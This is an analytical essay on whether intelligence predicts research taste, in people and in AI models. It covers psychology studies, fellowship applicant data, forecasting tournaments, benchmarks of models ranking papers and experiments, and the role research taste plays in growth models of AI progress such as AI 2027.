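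Sternberg had expected the sorting test to group with his tests of scientific reasoning rather than with the tests of fluid intelligence. It grouped with the fluid tests in the first study, stood alone in the second, and grouped with Letter Sets in the third. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that the task is largely analytical, because students judge impact but don't have to create it. Since they had expected otherwise, they are unlikely to have designed the test in a way that favoured intelligence.

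### What the four studies show together

None of the four samples is large enough to be informative by itself. With 59 students, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.2 only about one time in three. Sternberg and his colleagues don't combine the four Letter Sets figures, but the arithmetic is simple. The usual method converts each correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

because *z* has a nearly constant margin of error for a given sample size. The four values are 0.213, -0.100, 0.213 and 0.332. Weighting each by its number of students minus three (56, 51, 103 and 72) gives an average of 0.187, which converts back to a correlation of 0.18. The standard error of the average *z* is 1/√282, or about 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.29.

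This interval applies if all four studies estimate the same true correlation. If the true correlation varies with the materials, the interval widens to about 0.01 to 0.33. The three 2020 figures for Number Series (0.23, 0.11 and 0.10) average 0.14. So the relationship is probably positive, but weak on these raw figures.

The correlation is low partly because the tests were short and not very reliable. In the 2020 studies, reliability was between 0.63 and 0.69 for Letter Sets and between 0.58 and 0.78 for the sorting test. Correcting for this unreliability raises the pooled correlation from 0.18 to about 0.28. At that correlation, the more intelligent of two students would be the better sorter 59% of the time.

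The students also came from a selective university. In the 2025 study, their SAT scores had a standard deviation of about 68 points on each section, compared with about 114 nationally. If their fluid intelligence varied less than other people's by the same proportion, the correlation in the general population would be about 0.44. That estimate is probably too high, because the university selected students for SAT scores and grades rather than for skill at letter puzzles.

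SAT scores did not correlate significantly with sorting in 2025, but only 65 students reported them, and a sample of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.2 nearly two times in three. The number of scientific articles a student read per month correlated with sorting at 0.27, about as strongly as Letter Sets did. This fits the view that people learn judgement from exposure to research, although students who already have a feel for science may also choose to read more of it. Students with higher Number Series scores tended to read somewhat fewer articles (a correlation of -0.24). If reading does improve judgement, this would have offset part of their advantage in ability.

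Students in the 2025 study also designed their own studies on teenage depression, face masks and climate policy, aiming for high impact. Their design scores correlated at 0.33 with their sorting scores, but not significantly with their scores on either test of fluid intelligence. So intelligence may help more with judging research than with thinking of it, as Sternberg's comparison of multiple-choice and open questions also suggested. But the design scores came from three raters who judged novelty and usefulness, and nobody knows what impact the studies would have had.

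### What old papers leave out

Telling papers with two thousand citations from papers with ten is much easier than choosing between two reasonable projects. If the two groups lie three standard deviations apart on a bell curve of impact, a student who sorts 73% of the papers correctly has a validity of about 0.38 and would pick the better of two ordinary papers only about 62% of the time. The cues that expose a trivial paper, such as a very narrow subject, may also be useless for telling a good project from an excellent one. Conference reviewers, who were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones, seem to have had this problem.

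The students also had the benefit of hindsight. A successful idea spreads into textbooks, lectures and newspapers, so the paper's title sounds important even to someone who has never read it. Many of them were taking courses in behavioural science, and the highly cited papers in the first study came from introductory psychology textbooks, so some students may have recognised them. The abstracts also described the results, which nobody has when choosing a project.

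The test also leaves out cost and feasibility, since every paper in it describes finished work. A student could get full marks by favouring big subjects, then spend ten years as a researcher making no progress on consciousness. If intelligence helps people recognise when a problem is tractable, it might matter more for choosing real projects than for sorting papers. But the students had no stake in any of the papers, whereas a researcher choosing a project has to resist fashion and attachment to her own ideas, and the ability to do so may have little to do with intelligence.

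### Applicants to an alignment fellowship

An analysis of the MATS mentoring programme, dated 10 May 2026, also provides some data on people who want to do alignment research (MATS, 2026). It describes its samples and methods in some detail, but it deserves less trust than a signed report because it has no named author and is on a general-purpose web host rather than the programme's official site.

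About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round. A language model graded their materials, and those interested in empirical research received a composite score. Research skills made up half of the score, technical execution (software engineering, machine-learning engineering and mathematics) 35%, and soft skills 15%. Roughly the top 600 then applied to particular mentors, many of whom asked them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction as a test of research taste.

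*Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports a correlation of 0.03 between taste scores and composite scores among 393 applicants. For a sample of this size, the 95% interval is about -0.07 to 0.13. Taken at face value, strong research experience and technical skill barely predicted an applicant's taste.

An unreliable taste test doesn't seem to explain the result, though it would be the simplest explanation. According to *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, the two parts of the test correlated at 0.64, which implies a reliability of about 0.78 for the whole. Applicants in the top tier were also about four times as likely as those in the bottom tier to appear on a mentor's ranked list (47% against 12%). This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because mentors who asked for the test presumably took its results into account. The sample also includes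 24 applicants whom the programme flagged for misusing AI tools. They averaged 64 points, as high as the top tier, and including them could have hidden a slight relationship.

Selection could have hidden a larger correlation between taste and the composite. If the correlation were 0.2 among all applicants, admitting only those with the top 600 composites would reduce it to about 0.10, which the data can't rule out. A correlation of 0.3 would fall only to about 0.16, so the cut alone can't hide one that large.

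People also select themselves before they apply. Suppose that technical skill and judgement correlate at 0.3 among everyone who considers applying, but the quarter with the lowest combined total don't apply. The correlation among those who do apply is then about zero, because most applicants with weak technical skills have good judgement. If a programme accepted only the top quarter of the whole group by total, the correlation among the people it accepted would be about -0.38. The result of 0.03 is therefore compatible with a moderate relationship among potential researchers. It still matters to a mentor reading applications, because a strong technical record was no guide to which applicants would do well on the taste test.

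The analysis also looked at CodeSignal, a commercial coding test that applicants took in three earlier rounds. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that accepted applicants outscored rejected ones in 70% to 78% of comparisons. But among participants, scores correlated with mentors' later ratings at -0.11, -0.18 and 0.02, in samples of 57, 70 and 71. Pooled the same way as Sternberg's figures, the correlation is about -0.09, with an interval from -0.23 to 0.05.

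Technical ability may still help with choosing research. The mentors rated participants' skill in their area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission, but not their taste. Coding scores didn't predict even the ratings for execution (-0.09, -0.08 and -0.04), although programming must help somewhat with experiments on neural networks. The most likely reason is that participants with low coding scores got into the programme because of other strengths. Participants rated highly on one scale also tended to be rated highly on the others, which suggests that the ratings partly reflected mentors' general impressions. Both effects could also hide a real link between intelligence and taste.

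Neither the composite nor the coding test is an IQ test, and a language model's grade for someone's CV depends heavily on the opportunities that person has had. The MATS data are therefore much weaker evidence about intelligence than Sternberg's, despite the larger sample.

### Forecasting world events

Better evidence on intelligence and foresight comes from political forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers who estimated the probability of events such as North Korea testing a nuclear device by a certain date. Forecasters can't influence the outcome, so their scores measure judgement separately from execution.

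Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed 743 of these volunteers and 199 questions from the first two years. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. On a question with two possible answers, someone who gives 75% to the correct one scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and a perfect forecast scores zero. The table shows how various measures correlated with accuracy, with signs reversed so that a positive correlation means higher values went with better forecasts.

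| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often people updated their forecasts | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Raven's matrices (fluid intelligence) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

The correlation for Raven's matrices, a test of visual patterns, is close to the 0.18 from Sternberg's sorting test, and correcting for unreliable measurement raises it to about 0.29. The correlation in the general population is probably higher, because these forecasters were also an able group. They did nearly as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers.

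Updating predicts accuracy at least partly because people who revise a forecast in the final week have more news to go on. When Mellers and colleagues considered only people's first forecasts, the association with updating disappeared, while the others remained strong. The effects of teams and training are easier to interpret because the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to them.

Intelligence also seemed to matter less as the tournament went on. The correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy was 0.22 for the first 50 questions and 0.10 for the last 50. Perhaps practice and feedback let less able forecasters catch up, as we would expect if judgement is learned. But the questions also changed, and the later years don't fit this explanation very well.

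*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the project. Volunteers who returned after an earlier year were no more accurate than newcomers, which suggests that a year of feedback had not taught them much. Cognitive ability, measured by Raven's matrices and tests of numeracy and reflection, predicted accuracy every year. Raven's scores alone were a poor predictor in the last two years, but numeracy remained a good one. So the fall in the correlation may have had more to do with the particular test than with intelligence in general.

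The training took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. Among other things, it taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened in the past. Chang and colleagues found that training explained more of the differences in accuracy than cognitive ability did. By their figures, it helped roughly as much as an extra two standard deviations of ability within this group. The most able forecasters did not consistently gain more from it than the rest. If an hour of advice on judging research had a similar effect, it would improve a laboratory's choices at a much lower cost than looking for cleverer scientists.

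General intelligence may also be too broad a measure. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that sensitivity to base rates and skill at revising probabilities predicted forecasting accuracy even after controlling for traditional measures of intelligence. The hour-long test explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, but it includes real forecasting questions, so it partly measures the same ability it is meant to predict. Research taste could likewise depend on a few specific skills that intelligence tests only partly cover.

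Forecasting is only part of choosing research. The tournament's questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters knew exactly what would count as an answer. IARPA chose the questions, so forecasters didn't have to decide what was worth asking. Being able to predict experimental results would help a scientist greatly, but she would still have to judge which results mattered.

### A study that would settle the matter

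Research on forecasting offers a model for a better study. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 170 people recruited on Facebook a long battery of tests, including Raven's matrices, number series and tasks on revising probabilities, and had them forecast the answers to 15 questions about world events. In a second sample of more than 1,000 people, scores on a shorter selection of tests were strongly related to forecasting accuracy. A similar study of research taste would ask people to forecast the outcomes of research projects instead.

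A study of this question would need people whose intelligence varies widely but who know a similar amount about the field, perhaps because they have all taken the same short course. They would take several good intelligence tests and a test of their knowledge, then rate a list of proposed projects. Separate teams would carry out every project, including those everyone rated badly, and experts who hadn't seen the ratings would judge the value of the results. Comparing the ratings with the experts' judgments would give each participant's validity, meaning how well their ratings predicted the value of the results. Participants would also propose projects for the same teams to carry out, so that the study could measure the ability to think of good projects separately from the ability to recognise them.

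The number of projects matters as much as the number of people. If participants' true validities average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, chance would account for about four-fifths of the differences between their measured validities with 20 projects, and a little under half with 100. If intelligence also correlates with true validity at 0.3, and the intelligence tests have a reliability of 0.8, a study would need about 200 participants rating 100 projects, or nearly 600 rating 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship.

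Funding 100 projects may be feasible, since AI agents in Kanke's study ran 415 small machine-learning experiments without any human labour on the experiments themselves. Human judges could rate a similar set of experiments before the agents ran them, which would be a fair test of tactical choices, at least in machine learning.

Strategic choices take too long to test in this way. Researchers could instead give participants old grant proposals from a field they don't know and compare their ratings with what the projects achieved. Participants would have to work without looking anything up, and the sample would lack most unfunded proposals. But participants would be judging plans rather than finished papers, and would have to consider whether the work was feasible as well as whether it sounded important.

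## Do more capable AI models judge research directions better?

Researchers struggle to find people who differ widely in intelligence but know about the same amount about a field. Ability is much easier to vary with AI models. An experimenter can give the same test to a model that barely follows the question and to one that outperforms most graduates, and university admissions haven't narrowed the range of ability. But comparing models doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, because larger and newer models usually know more as well as reason better.

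More capable models do better on most of these tests, though by less than one might expect from their progress in mathematics and programming. Training a model to judge research directions can make up for a large difference in size. Even the strongest models seem poor at picking the best of their own ideas.

### Guessing which paper earned more citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of models by size. It tests models on 1,000 pairs of papers. The two papers in each pair come from the same field and period, but one has significantly more citations. The model reads their titles, abstracts and dates and predicts which has more citations. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and must be right both times to score, so random guessing scores 25%.

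The table shows the scores of five models from the Qwen2.5 family before and after training on such pairs. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and having more of them generally makes a model more capable.

| Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| 3 billion | 28.0% | 72.8% |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 76.6% |
| 14 billion | 58.2% | 79.9% |
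| 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.5% |

Accuracy rises with size in both columns. The smallest model scored far below random guessing, which is only possible if it usually picked the same position regardless of which paper was there. Some of the early improvement therefore comes from reducing this position bias, but accuracy keeps rising among the larger models, where the bias matters less. Newer models also do better for their size. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and no special training did as well as the older model with 14 billion. GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, scored 81.6% without special training.

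These pairs are fairly easy because the two papers differ a lot in citations. A much smaller test used 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, nearly all of them closely matched because the collection excluded papers with fewer than 20 citations. Models read a one-paragraph summary of each paper's core idea and chose between pairs. Researchers compared the resulting ranking with how fast the papers gained citations over 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker open models all did about equally badly.

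Thirty-eight papers are too few to show that capability stops helping once the choice is hard, although the result looks like evidence for that. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be distinguishable from zero, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference between strong and weak models. The models also had little information to judge from. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introductions and methods sections instead, its ranking correlated at 0.53 with the real one, but those sections often hint at how well the method worked.

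### Proposing experiments and ranking them

Citations depend on much besides the choice of project, so it helps to look at the results of actual experiments. In Kanke's study, six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments inspired by each, once working alone and once as a team of several copies of the same model. For each experiment, the model set a threshold in advance, such as an improvement of 5 percentage points, and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. Then it ranked the five experiments. Two coding agents ran the experiments for all six models, so a weaker model's proposals did not suffer from its weaker programming.

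An experiment counted as worthwhile if it was valid and followed its plan, three AI auditors gave it a median rating of at least 2 out of 3 for research value, and two other AI judges found no close earlier work. The first four models in the table are the larger ones. The fourth column counts ideas that went beyond the original paper and that few researchers would have listed. The last column shows how well each model forecast the results of all the experiments from only the paper and the plans, measured as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

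| Model | Worthwhile out of five, alone | Worthwhile out of five, as a team | Non-obvious ideas | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 | 3.29 | 42 | 0.179 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 | 2.86 | 7 | 0.192 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 | 3.14 | 10 | 0.181 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 | 3.71 | 42 | 0.182 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 | 2.00 | 13 | 0.216 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 12 | 0.205 |

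About three in five of the larger models' experiments were worthwhile, compared with one in five of the smaller models'. The smaller models mostly proposed experiments that ran properly but were uninformative. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were valid as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but they gave informative evidence about the hypothesis about half as often (38% compared with 74%). The ability to design informative experiments is a large part of tactical taste, and here it clearly improves with capability.

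More capable models were not always more original. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 are far more capable than the two small models but had fewer non-obvious ideas. They stayed close to the paper and often checked its claims. The two models with the most non-obvious ideas both come from OpenAI, so a company's training methods may affect originality as much as capability does. OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, had far fewer than those two, so capability probably matters too.

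The forecasts are the study's best evidence on judging experiments rather than proposing them, because all six models judged the same experiments from the same information. Predicting the average success rate for every experiment would produce an error of 0.240. The larger models' errors were about 24% lower than this on average, and the smaller models' were about 12% lower. The more capable models therefore forecast better, but even the best were far from accurate.

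The rankings were less impressive. Across all models, the top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the first experiment the model wrote down did about as well, with the top-ranked experiment ahead by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval -8 to 15). The top-ranked experiment was no more likely than a random one to be worthwhile. Models tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them largely in that order.

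Devising experiments also did not seem to make a model much better at forecasting how they would turn out. The model had read the code and searched the literature, but its forecasts were not measurably better than those of a fresh copy given only the paper and the five plans. A human researcher who had spent a week on a proposal would expect to know more about its prospects than a colleague who had read only the summary.

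The rankings are limited evidence of how well the models judge research directions. The models had information that every experiment would run, whatever its rank. The three auditors were language models that had seen the results, and two of them were also among the models being tested. No human researchers ranked the same experiments, and they might have done no better.

### Anticipating what researchers do next

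Zhong and colleagues compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with papers from 2026, using the research community as the standard. They measured how much each proposal's reference list overlapped with that of the most similar paper. They also used a language model to compare ideas on five elements: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rare elements counted for more, because two papers on the same broad problem have less in common than two with the same plan.

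Researchers don't duplicate one another's work either, so the team scored the 2026 papers against each other to get a human baseline. The models reached about 26% of that baseline for citations and 18% for ideas. The baseline for ideas is itself low, since the other papers covered on average only about 12% of a paper's idea. The models' proposals covered about 2%. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals brought the models only slightly closer to the baseline.

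More capable models did no better on this measure. The two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level for ideas. The four newer models averaged 14%, even though their training data may have included some of the 2026 papers. Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched the most ideas but got by far the lowest ratings in the blind expert review.

Those expert ratings suggest a different conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 4 Scout's proposals averaged 22.5 overall, those of the other five models between 36 and 47, and the human papers 49.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 46.9, came close to the human papers. If the choice of best model depends this much on whether it is based on matching or quality, matching is probably a poor way to compare models' taste. The difference may arise because vague proposals match more papers. The test also included no flagship model from the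 leading companies, so it provides little evidence about the most capable systems.

Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, did test such models, with a method that resembles the game of Twenty Questions. A model tries to work out the central idea of a deep-learning paper that it hasn't seen. It asks multiple-choice questions and says in advance how likely it thinks each answer is. A second model, which knows the paper, picks the right answer. If the guesser had given that answer a probability *p*, it pays

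cost = −log₂ *p* bits

Telling a model that the paper is about computer vision gives it 1.74 bits of help if it had assigned that a 30% chance, but only 0.15 bits if it had assigned 90%. The total number of bits therefore measures how much help the model needed, and a model that needs *K* bits has a chance of at least 2 to the power −*K* of reaching the idea on its own.

Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each needed a median of about 70 bits of help to reach the ideas in 87 popular papers from May to September 2026, while the weaker open model GLM 5.3 needed 102. Each bit is a factor of two, so a gap of 30 bits is a factor of about a billion in the guaranteed minimum chance of reaching an idea unaided. Wen and colleagues also compared GLM 5.3 with its predecessor, which has the same base model but different later training. On a looser version of the test, the predecessor needed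 a median of 101 bits and GLM 5.3 needed 53. So models can get much better at anticipating research without getting larger.

A model that needs 70 bits of hints is still guaranteed only a tiny chance of proposing any particular paper's idea, which helps explain why the proposals in the study by Zhong and colleagues so seldom matched. Needing fewer hints is also only indirect evidence of taste, because it shows that a model has a better sense of where its field is going, and a researcher with excellent taste might want to go in a different direction.

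Choosing between two given directions should be easier than thinking of one. In Trehan and Chopra's test of next steps, eight models picked the step that the project's authors recommended, regardless of which step came first, in 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 pairs. Random guessing would score 25%. But a crude rule that picks whichever step is worded more like the project's description would have agreed with the authors in 80% of pairs, more than any of the models.

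The models' disagreements with the authors followed a pattern. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the alternative to the authors' choice, often because it involved scaling the work up or testing how far it generalised. If models share such preferences, a laboratory that asks several of them for a second opinion will get less independent advice than it expects. Nobody pursued both directions, so it is unknown whether the models or the authors were right.

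### Training models on the judgement itself

If researchers learn taste from feedback, a model should be able to learn it from how past research turned out. Tong and colleagues tried this with citations. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the standing of the journals that published the work. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used the results of experiments. Guessing would score 25% on all three tests.

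| Record | Trained model | Same model before training | Best untrained model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 82.7% | 69.7% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) |
| Journal standing, in management | 59.2% | about 25% | 38.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Experimental results | 77.1% | 20.1% | 61.1% (GPT-5) |

For citations, the team built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million published up to 2024. During training, the model wrote out its reasoning on a pair several times and chose a paper each time, receiving a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Training then made the kinds of reasoning that scored above the average for that pair more likely. The resulting model has 30 billion parameters. Its lead over GPT-5.4 on 1,000 pairs is too small to mean much, but GPT-5.4 is much more expensive.

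The benefits of training seem to carry over to other fields and later papers. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were newer than anything in its training pairs. A version trained only on computer science improved from 69.7% to 76.4% on the full test, with gains in mathematics and physics too. Training also raised scores by 8 to 12 points on pairs matched by author and institution or by topic, so the model wasn't simply learning to recognise famous laboratories.

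In the first table in this section, the trained model with 1.5 billion parameters almost equalled the untrained model with 32 billion. But the largest trained model was 20 points ahead of the smallest, so training on feedback reduced the advantage of size without removing it. This is roughly what one would expect if judgement has to be learned and more able learners end up better at it.

In a study of eight social sciences by Gong and colleagues, experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers. The team reduced every article to a short pitch with the research question and theoretical framing, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal. They then trained small models on a few thousand pitches labelled with the journal's tier and tested how well the models predicted the tier of articles published after June 2025. Accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in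 psychology. Training for all eight fields required about $80 in fees and 72 hours on one advanced graphics processor.

In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members took the same test. Individually, they were right 36.2% of the time, and when a majority agreed, the majority was right 41.6% of the time. Eleven leading AI models averaged 31.1%, barely above guessing. A model with 4 billion parameters did better than both groups, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has better taste.

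But much of the untrained models' failure was due to leniency. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. When three leading models only had to pick the better of two pitches, they were right 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a trained GPT-4.1 model. So they could tell better pitches from worse ones fairly well but misjudged the journals' cutoffs between tiers. The editors had no labelled examples to practise on. Some of their "errors" may also have been sound judgments, since a journal's decision depends on methods and results missing from the pitch.

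Experimental results are a firmer standard than citations or journals. Mule and colleagues collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which list how well different methods perform on the same task. A model reads the research goal and descriptions of two methods, without results, and predicts which scored higher. An 8-billion-parameter model did worse than chance before training but was right 77.1% of the time afterward, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

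That lead mostly disappeared on newer leaderboards from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, where the same trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. A version that had also learned to reason about its answers scored slightly higher, at 49.1%. So most of what the small model had learned was probably specific to language-processing tasks, where it had seen thousands of comparisons. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is well behind the best models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether small trained models would still beat the best models.

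More capable models may still have an advantage if the test changes. When Gong and colleagues shortened the management pitches to brief statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1's score fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the score of a much smaller model from the same family fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. A laboratory that wants advice on a new kind of project is in a similar situation, because it doesn't have thousands of past examples to train a model on.

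Longer reasoning has had mixed effects. GPT-5 improved from 57.7% to 61.1% on the experimental results when it reasoned more, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on journal tiers with extensive reasoning than with none (31.2% against 32.3%). In Wen and colleagues' guessing game, raising Claude Opus 5 to its maximum effort worsened its median score from 45 to 55 bits, while Claude Fable 5.1 improved by about 2 bits. Perhaps reasoning helps when the answer follows from technical facts, such as whether a method suits a task, and less when it depends on a community's standards.

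The record limits any judge trained this way, just as a mentor's judgement limits a student's. There may also be no single standard to learn. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked quantum researchers to compare proposals and found that some had opposite preferences about the same pairs, for instance when one direction was more novel and the other more widely applicable.

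Another problem is that training a model to propose ideas a judge prefers may not produce ideas that work better in practice. Tong and colleagues had a model propose several follow-ups to a paper, used their citation judge to compare every pair of proposals, and rewarded each proposal based on the share of comparisons it won. After this training, three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's about 80% of the time, but nobody carried out the ideas. Kanke cites two studies by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the advantage disappeared once people had carried out the ideas.

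### Correcting researchers' wrong turns

Most of these tests use finished papers or invented projects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a comparison based on decisions the company's researchers made while working with its AI model, Claude, between January and March 2026. The company found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

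Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%. With 129 cases, the margin of error is about 8 or 9 points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The decisions were tactical ones about what to try next in an investigation, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

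Anthropic points out that this is not a fair contest between people and models, because it deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Opus 4.5's result looks rather poor in that light, since it did no better than even against known mistakes. A fair contest would also include the many moments when the researcher chose well, and a model could often lose in those cases. The judge was also a Claude model, which may favour suggestions that resemble its own. The comparison does show that a more capable model made better choices than a less capable one in the same situations. Anthropic still sees large gaps between its models and people in choosing goals.

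### Why forecasting has improved faster

Progress has been quicker in forecasting world events. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, programs that people build around AI models. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Their lead fell to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 by summer, far too small to distinguish from zero. The 20.03-point lead was the largest on record, so measuring from it somewhat exaggerates the bots' progress, but the professionals' average lead over the four seasons up to then was still about 14 points.

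The best individual people remain ahead. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in summer 2026. Skill in building the bots also matters, since a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the top ten, trailing the professionals by about 12 points. But the organisers of a second benchmark, *ForecastBench*, conclude in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI models are now probably level with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of accuracy.

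Among people, intelligence predicted forecasting accuracy about as well as it predicted skill at sorting famous papers from forgotten ones. The two skills need not improve together in AI models, however, because forecasting provides much better feedback. Most forecasting questions have a definite answer within months, so people who build forecasting bots can see how well their methods work and correct them.

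Someone choosing experiments also has to decide which answers are worth knowing, and good forecasts can make that decision worse. In Kanke's study, the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the original paper were worthwhile at least as often as the rest, but their results passed the thresholds less often. The models' top-ranked experiments passed 47% of the time and their bottom-ranked ones 29%. Because the models favoured experiments that were likely to succeed, they were unlikely to pick out the more informative ones.

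## What forecasts of AI progress assume about research taste

AI companies could use their models' research taste to build more capable models, and those models might then have better taste. Some forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how strong this feedback loop is.

The best-known forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems go from fully automating coding to outperforming the best people at every cognitive task within about a year. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a company with unlimited programmers would soon run short of computing power for experiments, so even infinitely fast coding might speed up its research only about 15-fold. Better choices of experiments would help make up for the shortage, because a researcher whose experiments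 are worth five times as much gets five times the value from the same chips. Lifland therefore expects any very fast acceleration to come mostly from research taste, in which he includes interpreting experiments as well as choosing them.

AI 2027 estimated how long people alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. Suppose people would need three years to turn a superhuman coder into an AI system that also has the taste of the best human researcher. If the coder made research five times faster, this would take about seven months. The speed-ups were based partly on surveys in which respondents estimated how much better the taste of a company's top researcher is than that of its median researcher. Lifland thinks the weakest part of the method was estimating how long people alone would take.

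### Taste as a quantity in a growth model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a new model that the group published in December 2025. A reader who had discussed the model with two of its authors set out its equations in a comment. Taste, *T*, is the value a researcher gets from each experiment, scaled so that the median researcher's taste is 1. Experiment throughput, *X*, depends on coding labour and computing power. Research effort is *T* multiplied by *X*.

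Research effort improves *software efficiency*, *S*, which measures how much AI capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−β) × *T* × *X*

The parameter β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Making *S* ten times as large takes 10^β times as much accumulated research effort, or about twice as much if β is 0.315.

*Effective compute* is the computing power used for training multiplied by *S*, so it grows when a company buys more chips or finds better algorithms. The model assumes that taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of effective compute. If *m* is 0.25, for example, taste doubles whenever effective compute grows 16-fold. The model therefore assumes that general ability improves research judgement, and *m* sets by how much.

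### When progress accelerates

Suppose the company gets no more chips and its experiment throughput stays the same. Effective compute then grows only through *S*, so taste is proportional to *S*^*m*. Substituting this into the equation for software efficiency gives

d*S*/d*t* = *k* × *S*^(1−β+*m*)

where *k* is a constant. Dividing by *S* gives the proportional growth rate, *k* × *S*^(*m*−β). If *m* is greater than β, this rate rises as *S* rises. Starting from *S* = 1, the solution is

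*S* = [1 − (*m* − β)*kt*]^(−1/(*m*−β))

which becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1/((*m* − β)*k*). If *m* equals β, growth is exponential at a steady rate. If *m* is less than β, *S* keeps growing but takes longer and longer to double.

By the same equation, taste doubles when *S* grows by a factor of 2^(1/*m*), and each doubling takes 2^(β/*m* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table compares two cases in which β is 0.315 and the first doubling takes a year. The lower value of *m* is the median estimate on Lifland's parameters, and the higher one is twice β.

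| | *m* = 0.248 | *m* = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling of taste | 1.21 years | 0.71 years |
| Fifth doubling | 2.1 years | 0.25 years |
| Five doublings in total | 7.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Ten doublings in total | 27 years | 3.3 years |
| Infinitely many doublings | never | 3.4 years |

The forecasters don't expect research taste to improve without limit. Their full model includes limits to intelligence, which they ignore here only to keep this condition simple. They call the accelerating case a *taste-only singularity*. With Lifland's parameters, it happens in 38% of their simulations, which draw each parameter from a range of plausible values. In 17% of the simulations, doublings speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

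Progress can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because companies keep buying chips and automating more of their coding. According to the reader's summary, the median simulation takes five years to get from full automation of coding to superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate is two years, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production.

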